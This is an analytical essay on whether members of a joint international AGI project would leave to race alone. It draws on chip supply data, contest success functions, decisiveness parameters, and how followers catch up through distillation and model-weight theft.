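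Several other countries could obstruct a solo American program. Taiwan makes its processors, South Korea makes much of its memory, and the Netherlands makes the machines that TSMC needs to expand. China also has some leverage. More than 5 percent of the equipment and materials that US chipmakers buy comes from China, which also has about 90 percent of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors (Ruberry 2026, *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*). The Netherlands and South Korea would be founding members of Forethought's project, so if the United States left, they could retaliate by restricting its chip supply. But the chips already in American data centers would keep working, so a supply ban would hurt a long solo program much more than a short one.

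China would not be a founder of Forethought's project, but it is the most plausible solo racer after the United States. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) calls AI "fundamentally a two-country race" and credits China with many capable AI engineers. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. By July 2026, the best Chinese model was probably Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, according to an interview in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). China has shown that it can follow closely, but it would need many more chips to race to win.

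It isn't clear how many AI chips China has. Epoch AI put China's share of the performance of the world's known AI clusters at 15 percent in May 2025, and later used customs records to estimate a share of about 10 percent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts the share at 11 percent, measured by electrical power, and assumes it will grow to about 15 percent by 2031. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that the cluster data include only systems that researchers could verify, so they should be read as a minimum. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power for AI. These figures leave out computers abroad, which Chinese companies can generally rent legally, though Washington could end that.

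Chinese-made chips don't yet fill the gap. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute, at least on paper specifications. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang 2026) reports that China has three of the 60 or so largest AI data centers operating or under construction. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the largest one, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

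This shortage is partly Beijing's choice. In November, about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report cited in *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026). Letting them in would quickly add a great deal of compute, but it would also make China more dependent on a supplier that Washington can cut off. Epoch AI already considers China 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

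### Europe, Asia and the Gulf

None of the other candidates could race to win today. They would all have to buy most of their AI chips from American companies, and the US government can block the sales.

The United Kingdom has researchers and a capable state, but too little compute and slow grid connections. Much of Google DeepMind is based there, but an American company owns it. RUSI judges that the United Kingdom and Canada lack the scale to compete for AGI. If the United Kingdom left a joint project, it could probably at best follow the leaders, and only with American chips.

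France and the rest of the EU have more money and industry, and France has nuclear power and ready sites for large data centers. But the EU has little computing power. All of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together seem to have less than the single cluster that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. More than a year after the European Commission announced its "AI Gigafactories", nobody had begun to build one. Leicht judges that France's Mistral, the continent's best-known AI developer, has not come close to the frontier. Europe's strongest outside option is to block others through ASML, and only the Dutch government could do that directly.

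Japan and South Korea are in a similar position. Both are important to the chip supply chain, but Japan had only a marginal share of the world's AI clusters in 2025, and South Korea had no major publicly known site in operation by mid-2026. More than half of South Korea's grid upgrades have run late, and one major transmission line is eight years behind schedule. South Korea could withhold memory chips, which the United States and China both want, but the United States could respond by withholding processors. Japan and South Korea also rely on the United States for their defense.

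India could become attractive for data centers if it built them faster. In the Carnegie study's financial model, cutting a year from India's construction times would lift it from fifth to second place among ten countries. A typical interstate power line takes 30 to 36 months, and land disputes often add years. One American company needed six years to open a 100-megawatt data center in Mumbai. To run a frontier program alone, India would also need chips from abroad and a domestic company able to train frontier models.

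The Gulf states have money and energy but lack chips and researchers. The UAE can order its state-owned utilities to put AI first, but its most prominent AI site, Stargate UAE, is OpenAI's, so hosting it gives the government little control over frontier AI. The site is also vulnerable to attack. Iran's military has publicly threatened it, and by one estimate the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after the US-Iran war began.

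### Could several middle powers leave together?

Members too weak to race alone might still leave and race together, which the stability test doesn't cover. Leicht's $500 billion plan describes such a group, most likely made up of the EU, Canada and Australia. Leicht doubts that the United Kingdom, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they value American security guarantees too highly. Leicht thinks the group could deploy a frontier model about two years after starting if the plan went well.

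The group would first need to buy chips whose sale Washington could block. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield," in which the group would respond to a cutoff by no longer selling EUV machines and raw materials to the American supply chain. This would also threaten Nvidia's business, so Nvidia might lobby Washington to keep the chip sales going. The plan depends on American officials believing that the group will fail. If it started to succeed, they might decide that stopping it was worth the damage.

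A breakaway group could also break apart, for example if the United States offered one member data centers and unrestricted chips to leave. To prevent this, Leicht suggests that members hand over most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the start, with no way to take them back. Even so, Leicht does not expect anyone to carry out the plan, and thinks middle powers should negotiate access to American AI while that still works.

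Others are more hopeful about cooperation but differ on its purpose. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, by researchers at Oxford and other institutions, proposes that "bridge powers" develop advanced AI together, and cites CERN and Airbus as precedents. Brookings thinks no coalition of middle powers can match American spending, and recommends concentrating on critical and regulated uses, where security and control matter more than cost. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, likewise argues that no middle power can attain independence, and prefers partnerships that combine different strengths. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also want a coalition of democracies, but one that includes the United States.

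Forethought presents an "Airbus for AGI" mainly as a threat that could persuade Washington to accept an international project. It argues that the threat might not need to be very credible, since the project would require little of the United States. For now, that seems the more realistic use of joint exit, because a group with less than a tenth of the world's compute would struggle to win a race, but its members could bargain better together than separately.

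### Would cheaper training widen the list?

The case for a longer list rests mostly on Chinese and open models. Chinese companies have used more efficient methods to make up for having fewer chips. Bloomberg Intelligence found that the performance gap between Chinese and American models fell to 6 percent in June 2026, from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, put the gap at about 3 percent in October (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). Anyone can also download open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Epoch AI finds that the best of these have trailed the leading closed models by an average of only four months since January 2026.

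However, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models could slip as much as nine months behind because of export controls, immature domestic chips and a crackdown on distillation. This doesn't directly contradict the shrinking percentages, because a gap in benchmark scores can narrow as both sides approach the maximum, even if the follower is still just as many months behind.

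The low training costs that Chinese companies report also cover only part of the expense. Leicht notes that a final training run may have cost a few million dollars in 2025, but that a frontier developer also pays for the experiments before it, further training afterwards, and running the AI agents that help with its research. A state that budgeted only for the final run would badly underestimate the cost of a solo program.

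Cheaper training does more to help a state catch up to today's frontier than to help it win a race. If a new algorithm cuts the cost of reaching today's frontier tenfold, more states can reach it, but a leader that learns of the algorithm can use it on far more chips and move further ahead. More states could win only if extra compute stopped helping much, or if a newcomer found a better method and kept it secret. Leicht considers a secret breakthrough unlikely, because the companies with the most compute and researchers are also the most likely to find one. MIRI accepts that better algorithms could eventually offset a large advantage in compute, but expects this to take a state with few chips many years, which would be too long for a member leaving a joint project if AGI is close.

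## From resources to odds of winning: contest success functions

A member that could run a frontier program alone still needs to estimate its chance of winning, p, from the resources on each side. Economists use contest success functions to make such estimates for lobbying, lawsuits, wars and patent races. Two formulas are the most common.

In both, x is the departing member's resources and y is the remaining members' combined resources. Using one number per side is a simplification, because one kind of input can't easily replace another. It also treats the remaining members as a single team. Bloch (2010) explains in *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts* that allies may put in less effort because they have to share the prize and can rely on one another's work.

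### The ratio form

The economist Gordon Tullock proposed the most common formula in 1980, in his work on lobbying:

p = xᵐ / (xᵐ + yᵐ)

Economists call this the ratio form, because the odds depend only on the ratio of x to y. When m is 1, the contest works like a raffle, and a member with 55 of 100 tickets has a 55 percent chance of winning. When m is 0, resources make no difference. As m grows toward infinity, the side with more resources becomes certain to win, however small its lead.

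Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived the formula from a list of axioms. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, sets them out roughly as follows:

- Any side that commits resources has some chance of winning.
- More resources improve a side's own odds and worsen its rivals'.
- Only the amount of resources matters, not who holds them.
- The odds among those who compete don't depend on the resources of anyone who stays out.
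- If one competitor drops out, the odds of the others keep the same proportions to one another.
- Multiplying everyone's resources by the same number leaves all the odds unchanged.

All the axioms except the last imply only that each side's odds of winning equal its share of the total "impact", where each side's impact is some increasing function of its resources. The last axiom makes that function xᵐ.

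Some of these axioms fit an AI race badly. Who holds the resources matters if one side has better methods or more experienced staff, so economists give each side's resources a weight. For example, if m is 1 and a member with 45 percent of the inputs uses them 50 percent more effectively than its rivals, its odds of winning rise from 0.45 to 0.55.

Corchón disputes the axiom about dropouts using the example of a three-team sports league. Two of the teams each have an even chance of winning, depending on how one of them does against the third. If the third team withdraws, one of the two becomes certain to win. Similarly, a third state in an AI race could publish methods that help a follower more than the leader, and its withdrawal would then hurt the follower more.

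### The difference form

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed making the odds depend on the difference between the two sides' resources:

p = 1 / (1 + exp[k(y − x)])

This is a logistic curve, and k sets how steep it is. Roussel and colleagues use a version of it in their model of a moratorium. The curve is steepest where the two sides commit equal resources. Hirshleifer thought this matched military experience, since an army gains most from reinforcements when they turn a slight disadvantage into a slight advantage. A side that commits nothing still has some chance of winning, which Hirshleifer justified by arguing that in real conflicts the loser may have refuges and the winner may tire or get distracted.

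Two formulas that give the same odds at one scale can diverge when both sides grow. Suppose the leaver has 55 units and the others have 45. With k at 0.04, a value Hirshleifer uses, the difference form puts the leaver's odds at 0.60, the same as the ratio form when m is 2. If both sides double their resources, the ratio form still gives 0.60, but the difference form gives 0.69 because the gap has grown from 10 units to 20. Because world AI capacity is growing fast, the same percentage lead would become much more decisive every year under the difference form.

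Each formula also follows from an assumption about luck. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) describes contests in which each side's performance depends on its effort and on chance, and the better performance wins. If chance adds to or subtracts from effort and follows a particular bell-like distribution, the result is the difference form. If chance multiplies effort, a suitable distribution gives the ratio form, in which a higher m means luck matters less.

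Replacing x and y with log x and log y turns the difference form into the ratio form, with k in place of m. This substitution is appropriate if each doubling of resources adds the same amount of progress. The choice between the forms therefore depends partly on whether an extra chip adds as much progress for a state that already has a million as for one that has a thousand. If it adds less, as seems likely, the ratio form is the better guide. The ratio form also gives a state without an AI program no chance of winning, which is sensible when the prize is for arriving first. The running example uses the ratio form from here on.

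### Decisiveness tempts the strong and deters the weak

The exponent m measures decisiveness, or how strongly a lead in resources raises the chance of winning. Hirshleifer called it the "mass effect parameter" in 1989, but *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) and the economist Ewerhart call it the "decisiveness parameter".

In the running example, staying is worth 33 and the break-even odds are 0.58. The table shows how decisiveness affects a member with 55 percent of the combined inputs and one with 20 percent. The last row gives the share a member needs to reach the break-even odds.

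| | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds with 55% of the inputs | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Value of leaving with 55% | 28.7 | 30.6 | 34.3 | 44.5 |
| Odds with 20% of the inputs | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| Value of leaving with 20% | 14.0 | 3.8 | −7.0 | −11.4 |
| Share needed to break even | 66% | 58% | 54% | 52% |

The stronger member stays when m is 1 and leaves when m is 2, with the switch at about 1.6. At every value of m in the table, the weaker member would do worse by leaving, and the more decisive the contest, the worse it would do.

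Decisiveness can also stop a weak member from leaving out of fear. Suppose a member has 20 percent of the inputs. If its partners race and it doesn't, it gets −6.5. When m is 1, racing against them would give it 3.8, so it leaves if it thinks the chance that the others will stay is below about 26 percent. When m is 2, racing against them would give it −7.0, so it would do slightly better not racing even if it were sure that everyone else was about to.

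Decisiveness is how reliably the better-resourced side wins, and the winner's advantage is the size of the prize. The two are easy to confuse because people call a race "winner-take-all" when either one is high. A lottery with a huge jackpot has a large winner's advantage but low decisiveness, since a person who buys twice as many tickets as anyone else will still probably lose. A friendly race between a sprinter and a jogger is highly decisive, even if the winner gets nothing.

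A change in decisiveness (m) can offset a change in the winner's advantage (W − L). With 55 percent of the inputs, an m of 1 and the usual winner's advantage of 90, leaving is worth 30.6. If m rises to 5 but the winner's advantage shrinks to 20 (with W at 65 and L at 45), leaving is worth 30.7. If the winner and loser got the same payoff, decisiveness wouldn't affect the decision.

### How a decisive race uses up the prize

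Each side's resources are fixed in the table, but a government can spend more to improve its odds, and so can its rivals.

Suppose two equal sides compete for a prize V, which is the extra amount the winner gets. Each side chooses how much to spend, and a side that spends x expects pV − x. Spending another unit pays as long as it raises pV by more than 1. In the ratio form, that unit raises pV by:

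mVxᵐ⁻¹yᵐ / (xᵐ + yᵐ)²

When the two sides spend the same amount, this simplifies to mV/4x. Setting it equal to 1 gives the amount at which neither side wants to change its spending:

x = mV/4

Each side still wins half the time, so it expects to keep V/2 − mV/4. When m is 1, each side spends a quarter of the prize's value and expects to keep a quarter, and when m is 2, it spends half and expects to keep nothing. The odds would also be even if neither side spent anything, so all the spending is waste from their point of view.

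The formula stops working when m is above 2, because each side would then expect a loss and do better by spending nothing. Spending nothing isn't stable either, because the other side could then win with a tiny amount. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, showed that a stable outcome exists in which both sides choose their spending at random. The two sides' combined spending equals the value of the prize on average.

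Baye and colleagues compare their theory with an earlier laboratory experiment by Millner and Pratt, in which pairs of people competed for $8. Together, the two players spent an average of 56 percent of the prize when m was 1, close to the predicted 50 percent, and 84 percent when m was 3. They spent more when the contest was more decisive, though people playing for $8 can't show how governments would behave.

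More competitors also mean more waste. In Corchón's formula, when m is 1, two equal sides together spend half the value of the prize, while five equal sides spend 80 percent. Members could therefore waste much more if the project broke up into five rival programs than if one member left.

Under the ratio form, two rivals can never settle on spending nothing, because the smallest investment by either would raise its chance of winning from one half to certainty. Hirshleifer considered this a serious flaw, since peace does sometimes occur. In the difference form, a small investment improves the odds only slightly. With k at 0.04 and a prize of 100, both sides spend nothing and expect 50 each. If one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100, only the first competes, spending about 66 and winning 93 percent of the time. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* reaches the related conclusion that rivals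 with no authority above them can continue to coexist only if decisiveness is low enough and they all have enough to live on.

In the running example, the winner gets 90 more than the loser if there is no catastrophe, so V is 0.85 × 90 = 76.5. When m is 1, two equal racers would each spend 19.1 instead of the assumed 5, and the value of leaving would fall from 26.75 to 12.6. When m is 2, the value of leaving would fall to −6.5, the same as a member gets if it stays while its partners race.

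A cost of 5 would be the natural result only if m were about 0.26, or if the racers wanted to spend more but couldn't. The second is realistic for AI because chips and power are in short supply. The shortages limit how much of the prize the race uses up, but they also raise prices, so the racers may still pay more without getting more.

Greater decisiveness therefore improves a strong member's odds but also raises spending on the race. Which effect is larger depends on how big the member's lead is. Suppose both sides can spend freely, but the stronger side's spending is more effective per unit. In equilibrium, both sides spend the same amount, mp(1 − p)V each, so their odds depend only on how effective their spending is.

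If the stronger side's spending is 1.22 times as effective as its rival's (a ratio of 55 to 45), leaving is worth 24.1 to it when m is 0.5, 16.6 when m is 1 and 9.4 when m is 1.5. The added cost from a higher m outweighs the better odds, and the member stays in the project. If its spending is four times as effective (80 to 20), leaving is worth 36.0 when m is 0.5 and 42.5 when m is 1. The better odds now outweigh the added cost, and the member leaves in both cases. Close races are the most wasteful because a little extra spending is most likely to change the result when the sides are nearly equal.

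Corchón gives a similar result for two sides that differ in how much they value the prize. When m is 1, the side that values the prize more does better in a contest than in an even split only if it values the prize at least 2.4 times as much as its rival. The same ratio applies if the sides value the prize equally but one spends more effectively. A modest advantage is therefore a weak reason to race when the alternative is an even split without the spending.

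Racers can also waste the prize by taking on more danger. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that keep advancing a technology until they choose to stop, with each advance risking a disaster that would end both firms' profits. In one example, a logistic formula divides the profits. If the firms' shares don't depend on who is ahead, the firms stop at a technology level of about 1.0. With a moderately steep formula, they can go on to about 3.5. But when the formula is very steep, a firm far ahead of its rival has little reason to continue, since it already gets almost all the profits.

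### How decisive would a race to AGI be?

Nobody can directly measure m for a race to AGI, because that would take many such races with known resources and winners. But m is high if extra resources produce a lot of progress and luck rarely changes the outcome.

A simple model of research gives an m of 1. In it, each side runs as many experiments as its resources allow, every experiment has the same chance of producing the best idea, and the side with the best idea wins. A side that runs 55 of 100 experiments then wins 55 percent of the time. Jia and colleagues credit this result to Baye and Hoppe, who also studied patent races, in which the first discovery wins. Those races match the ratio form with an m of 1 or less, and m would be below 1 if researchers got in one another's way or repeated the same experiments.

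If AGI takes many breakthroughs, luck tends to average out. Suppose a side with 55 percent of the inputs has a 55 percent chance of making each breakthrough first, and the side that makes most of them wins. With five breakthroughs, it wins 59 percent of the time, as if m were about 1.9. With 25, it wins 69 percent of the time, as if m were about 4. But this assumes that the breakthroughs are independent and that each side has to make its own. If followers can copy each breakthrough soon after it is made, an early lead counts for less and the last few steps matter more.

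The competition between the United States and China offers some indirect evidence about compute. By Epoch AI's figures, the United States has added about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022 and has stayed ahead every year since 2023. That record fits a wide range of values of m. If a separate contest had decided the lead each year, the United States would have had a 28 percent chance of winning four in a row when m is 0.5, 59 percent when m is 1 and 93 percent when m is 2. Low values look somewhat less likely, but real leads carry over from one year to the next, so the four years aren't separate contests.

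The length of the lead is further evidence about m. China's average lag of seven months seems short given how much less compute it has. How much a seven-month lead improves the odds of winning depends on how unpredictable the arrival of AGI is. If luck typically shifted the gap between the two arrival dates by 12 months, the follower would win about 26 percent of the time, which corresponds to an m of about 0.5. If luck typically shifted it by only three months, the follower would win about 1 percent of the time, and m would be about 2.

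Past lags have ranged from 4 to 14 months, which fits the smaller figure better. But ordinary model releases may be much easier to predict than AGI. Chinese companies have also learned from American models, so they might fall further behind a leader that kept its work secret. And total compute is a poor measure of research compute, since companies use much of it to serve customers.

Better methods, such as careful data selection, can partly make up for less compute. This suggests a lower m, but only weakly, because matching an existing model is easier than being the first to reach a new level. If Leicht is right that the best-resourced companies are also the most likely to find better methods, chance discoveries would also favor the side with more resources.

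AI that does AI research could make the race more decisive, because a small lead would help the leader build better AI researchers, which would increase its lead. A side with 55 percent of the inputs has 1.22 times as much as its rival. If AI made that side's effective research effort grow 8 percent a month faster than its rival's, the ratio would reach 2.7 in less than a year. The leader's chance of winning would then be 0.73 even in a contest with an m of 1, the same as with the original ratio of 1.22 and an m of 5.

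AI agents already do some of the work inside frontier companies, which makes this feedback plausible but doesn't show how strong it is. AI researchers still need compute and time for experiments, which could keep a small lead from growing quickly. A follower would also keep up more easily if it could copy or rent similar agents.

An m between about 0.5 and 2 seems reasonable for the race so far, though it could be higher if AI research starts to accelerate itself. For many members, this uncertainty hardly matters. In the example, a member with less than half of the combined inputs falls short of the break-even odds at any m. A member with 72 percent, the American share of the compute added since 2022, would exceed them at any m above about 0.35, provided that compute is a fair measure of its inputs and the race doesn't raise the member's costs. The value of m matters most for a member with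 slightly more than half.

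## How much of the prize a solo winner could keep

A solo winner keeps a large prize only if it can turn its lead into lasting power before the losers catch up. The losers would keep working after the race, and they could learn from whatever the winner had built. The running example has so far left this out by fixing the payoffs at 100 for the winner and 10 for everyone else.

### Would the first AGI give its owner a decisive advantage?

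The usual argument that a solo winner would gain a decisive advantage starts from the claim that AGI could do most or all human work. Large groups of AGI systems could also speed up research and production and improve a government's decisions. The winner's economy and technology would then pull far ahead of everyone else's, which would let it build a stronger military. Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct this argument to dispute it. They quote Aschenbrenner's version, that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage".

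Self-improving AI would strengthen the argument, because it could turn even a small lead into a large one.

Dung replies that the size of the lead may matter more than who gets to AGI first. The first state to reach some level of AI capability would dominate everyone only if a system at that level could beat any system one level below it. Progress may be smoother than that, so a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

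It isn't clear that anyone could get 15 levels ahead. Dung cites an argument by Miles Brundage and a co-author that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up to it. But AI systems might find more efficient training algorithms, and those gains might not diminish in the same way.

Even a large lead in AI would take time to become military power. Dung cites Ding and Dafoe, who conclude from the history of general-purpose technologies that a quick conversion is unlikely. If military strength depends mainly on large numbers of drones and other weapons, the winner still has to manufacture them.

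Nuclear weapons would also limit what a solo winner could take. The political scientist James Fearon contributed a chapter to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and Perry World House. According to the editors' introduction, he argues that AGI would not give anyone a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike, or a perfect defense against them. Either task would be extremely complex, and nobody could test the plan in the real world first. The defender could also use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, keep its systems off computer networks or find other ways to deliver its warheads. Even a state with huge economic and conventional military advantages therefore couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

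If Fearon is right, L, the payoff from losing, is higher for some members than for others. Of the nine founders in Forethought's proposal, only the United States and the United Kingdom have nuclear weapons. Several of the others rely on American protection, which would be of little use if the United States left and won. The argument rules out conquest of a nuclear power, but not economic dominance. A nuclear-armed loser could stay independent and still become much poorer and much less influential than the winner.

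### How rivals could catch up

The winner's knowledge could also spread to its rivals through publication, imitation, staff moves or theft, a process called diffusion. The model weights are the most complete copy a rival could get, because whoever has them can run the model without training it.

Dung concludes from security studies from 2024 and 2025 that AI companies can't currently prevent a state from stealing their model weights. One study rates security on five levels, the highest of which can withstand the top-priority operations of well-resourced states. Experts generally put AI companies at level two or three. Dung thinks it very unlikely that quick fixes over a few months could raise them to four or five, but accepts that AI might eventually help defenders more than attackers.

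A government could probably guard a solo program better than a company can, but the program would also become a top target for every rival's intelligence service. A rival that stole the model's weights would have a copy of only one version, and would still need chips to run it and enough skill to improve it. If the winner's models were improving quickly, the rival would have to keep stealing new versions to keep up.

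Rivals can also learn from a model through distillation, which means training their own models on its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

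In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities through another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, the largest such case it knew of (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). Alibaba did not immediately comment. All these counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses.

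People disagree about how much this copying helped. A Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judges that the exchanges attributed to DeepSeek would have a negligible effect on its next model, but describes Moonshot's and MiniMax's use as much broader.

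Benchmark scores can't settle how much of a solo winner's lead would be lost to copying. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, charts the gap between US and Chinese models on Epoch AI's capability index. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. SCSP warns that such data can't separate Chinese engineering from copying. Most of the narrowing also came before Anthropic reported any Chinese distillation campaigns, though earlier copying may have gone unnoticed.

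The effects of making copying harder are better evidence. By November 2026, Z.AI, another Chinese developer, was behind schedule on its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter partly blamed American companies' improved safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost access to computers abroad. A leader can therefore defend part of its lead. But Z.AI also released a smaller model in November, and says a new design lets that model match others about three to four times its size.

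Distillation is also a poor way to overtake a leader. AsiaOne notes that it can't reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who used the method themselves, warned that relying on it too much could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. Distillation does seem to make following cheaper. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined.

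Some diffusion is voluntary. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, less than two weeks after launching it. Researchers also move between companies and countries. Dung takes this openness as a sign that states aren't yet racing to AGI, since racers would keep their methods secret. If so, diffusion would slow once a member left to race.

A winner that keeps its AGI secret gives up the revenue from selling access, but selling access would give rivals answers to train their own systems on. The winner can still use a secret system to design weapons or do more AI research, and rivals could copy that work only through theft or espionage. Copying by rivals therefore threatens the commercial part of the prize more than the military part.

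### How far behind the followers are

Estimates of the current lag differ partly because they use different tests. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports the estimate DeepSeek published for its own V4 model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the same model on cybersecurity, software, mathematics, science and abstract reasoning, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The UK's AI Security Institute tested open-weight models on 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, some public and some private.

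| Follower | Test | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, early 2026 | Index of many benchmarks | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models | Public benchmarks | 4–6 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open-weight models | Private benchmarks | 8–10 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek's own estimate | 3–6 | CFR |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's tests | 8 | The Decoder |
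| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow cybersecurity tasks | 5 | AISI |
| Z.AI's GLM-5.2 | Narrow cybersecurity tasks | 4 | AISI |

Followers appear closer to the leaders on public benchmarks than on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for tests they have seen. It is also unclear whether the gap is shrinking. AISI found lags of 6 to 10 months in 2025, so followers have gained ground on its tasks. But *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found a slightly larger gap than the three months Epoch AI had reported the previous October.

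A follower can also be close overall but far behind in a skill that matters militarily. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat the leading American models in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of software that users see), and Axios published an article titled *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). SCSP puts K3 at 158 on Epoch AI's index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 163. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the five-point gap is about four months of progress.

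The gap was much wider in cybersecurity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could exploit 41 known flaws in browser software. K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so 20 times on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Still, K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

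These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. A solo winner that kept its best system secret could be further ahead than the comparisons would show. But a member that left a joint project would be racing partners that already knew many of its methods, so they might catch up faster than Chinese companies have caught up with American ones.

### What copying does to the break-even odds

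In the running example, leaving pays only if the member's expected prize, pW + (1 − p)L, exceeds (33 + 15 + 5) / 0.85, or about 62.35. Suppose copying lets the losers take 20 from the winner, so that W falls from 100 to 80 and L rises from 10 to 30. The break-even odds become:

p* = (62.35 − 30) / (80 − 30) ≈ 0.65

This is up from 0.58, so copying makes the project more stable. Without copying, a member with odds of 0.6 would leave, because leaving is worth 34.4 and staying is worth 33. With copying, leaving is worth only 31, so the member stays.

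But followers can gain without costing the winner anything. If a follower uses copied AI to cure diseases or run its hospitals, the winner is no worse off. Suppose L rises to 30 while W stays at 100:

p* = (62.35 − 30) / (100 − 30) ≈ 0.46

Losing is now less bad, so a member can accept worse odds. With an even chance of winning, leaving is worth 35.25 and the member leaves. The same leak of knowledge can hold a project together or break it up, depending on how much the winner loses when followers gain. In the example, when followers gain 20, the break-even odds rise only if the winner loses more than about 14. A loss that large seems more likely for military power, where one side's strength is the other's weakness, than for medicine or economic growth.

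In both cases, copying makes being left behind less harmful. When L is 30, a member that stays while its partners race gets 10.5 instead of −6.5. If W is 80, a member with even odds needs to be 72 percent confident that its partners will stay, down from 84 percent. If W is still 100, its confidence no longer matters, because it does better by leaving whether or not they stay.

Outsiders can copy the joint project too. If copying takes a fifth of the project's value, as it does of the solo winner's prize, S falls from 40 to 32. With W at 80 and L at 30, the break-even odds are then about 0.47 instead of 0.65. A fall in S of only about 3 would bring them back to 0.58. Copying therefore discourages exit most when the likely copiers are the other members, who already share the project's results and would need to copy only from a member that left.

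### Why a lead of months might be enough

How much a lag of a few months matters depends on how fast the leader is moving. At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a follower seven months behind trails by about 8 points, a gap Epoch AI compares to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If automated research made the frontier rise five times as fast, the same follower would trail by about 41 points. That is roughly the distance from the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in June 2023 to Claude Fable 5, which came out three years later.

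In Dung's terms, a leader that gains one level a month is seven levels ahead of a follower seven months behind, while a leader that gains three levels a month is 21 ahead. If dominance requires a lead of 15 levels, only the faster leader is dominant, even though both lead by seven months. CFR suggests that the American lead over China may already be growing as American companies use AI to develop their next models.

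The calculation assumes that the follower takes just as long to catch up when the leader speeds up. It might catch up sooner if it could steal each new model or speed up its own research in the same way. A follower that goes through the same acceleration seven months later will also close most of the gap once the leader's progress slows, so the leader would have to use its advantage before then.

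A state with a lead in AGI could attack computer networks or design new technology within months, because the work is mostly software. It could also secure its models and cut off its rivals' chips, which would lengthen its lead. Building large numbers of weapons, factories and power plants takes longer, even with excellent designs. A short lead is therefore more likely to be decisive if the winner needs only software and the equipment it already has.

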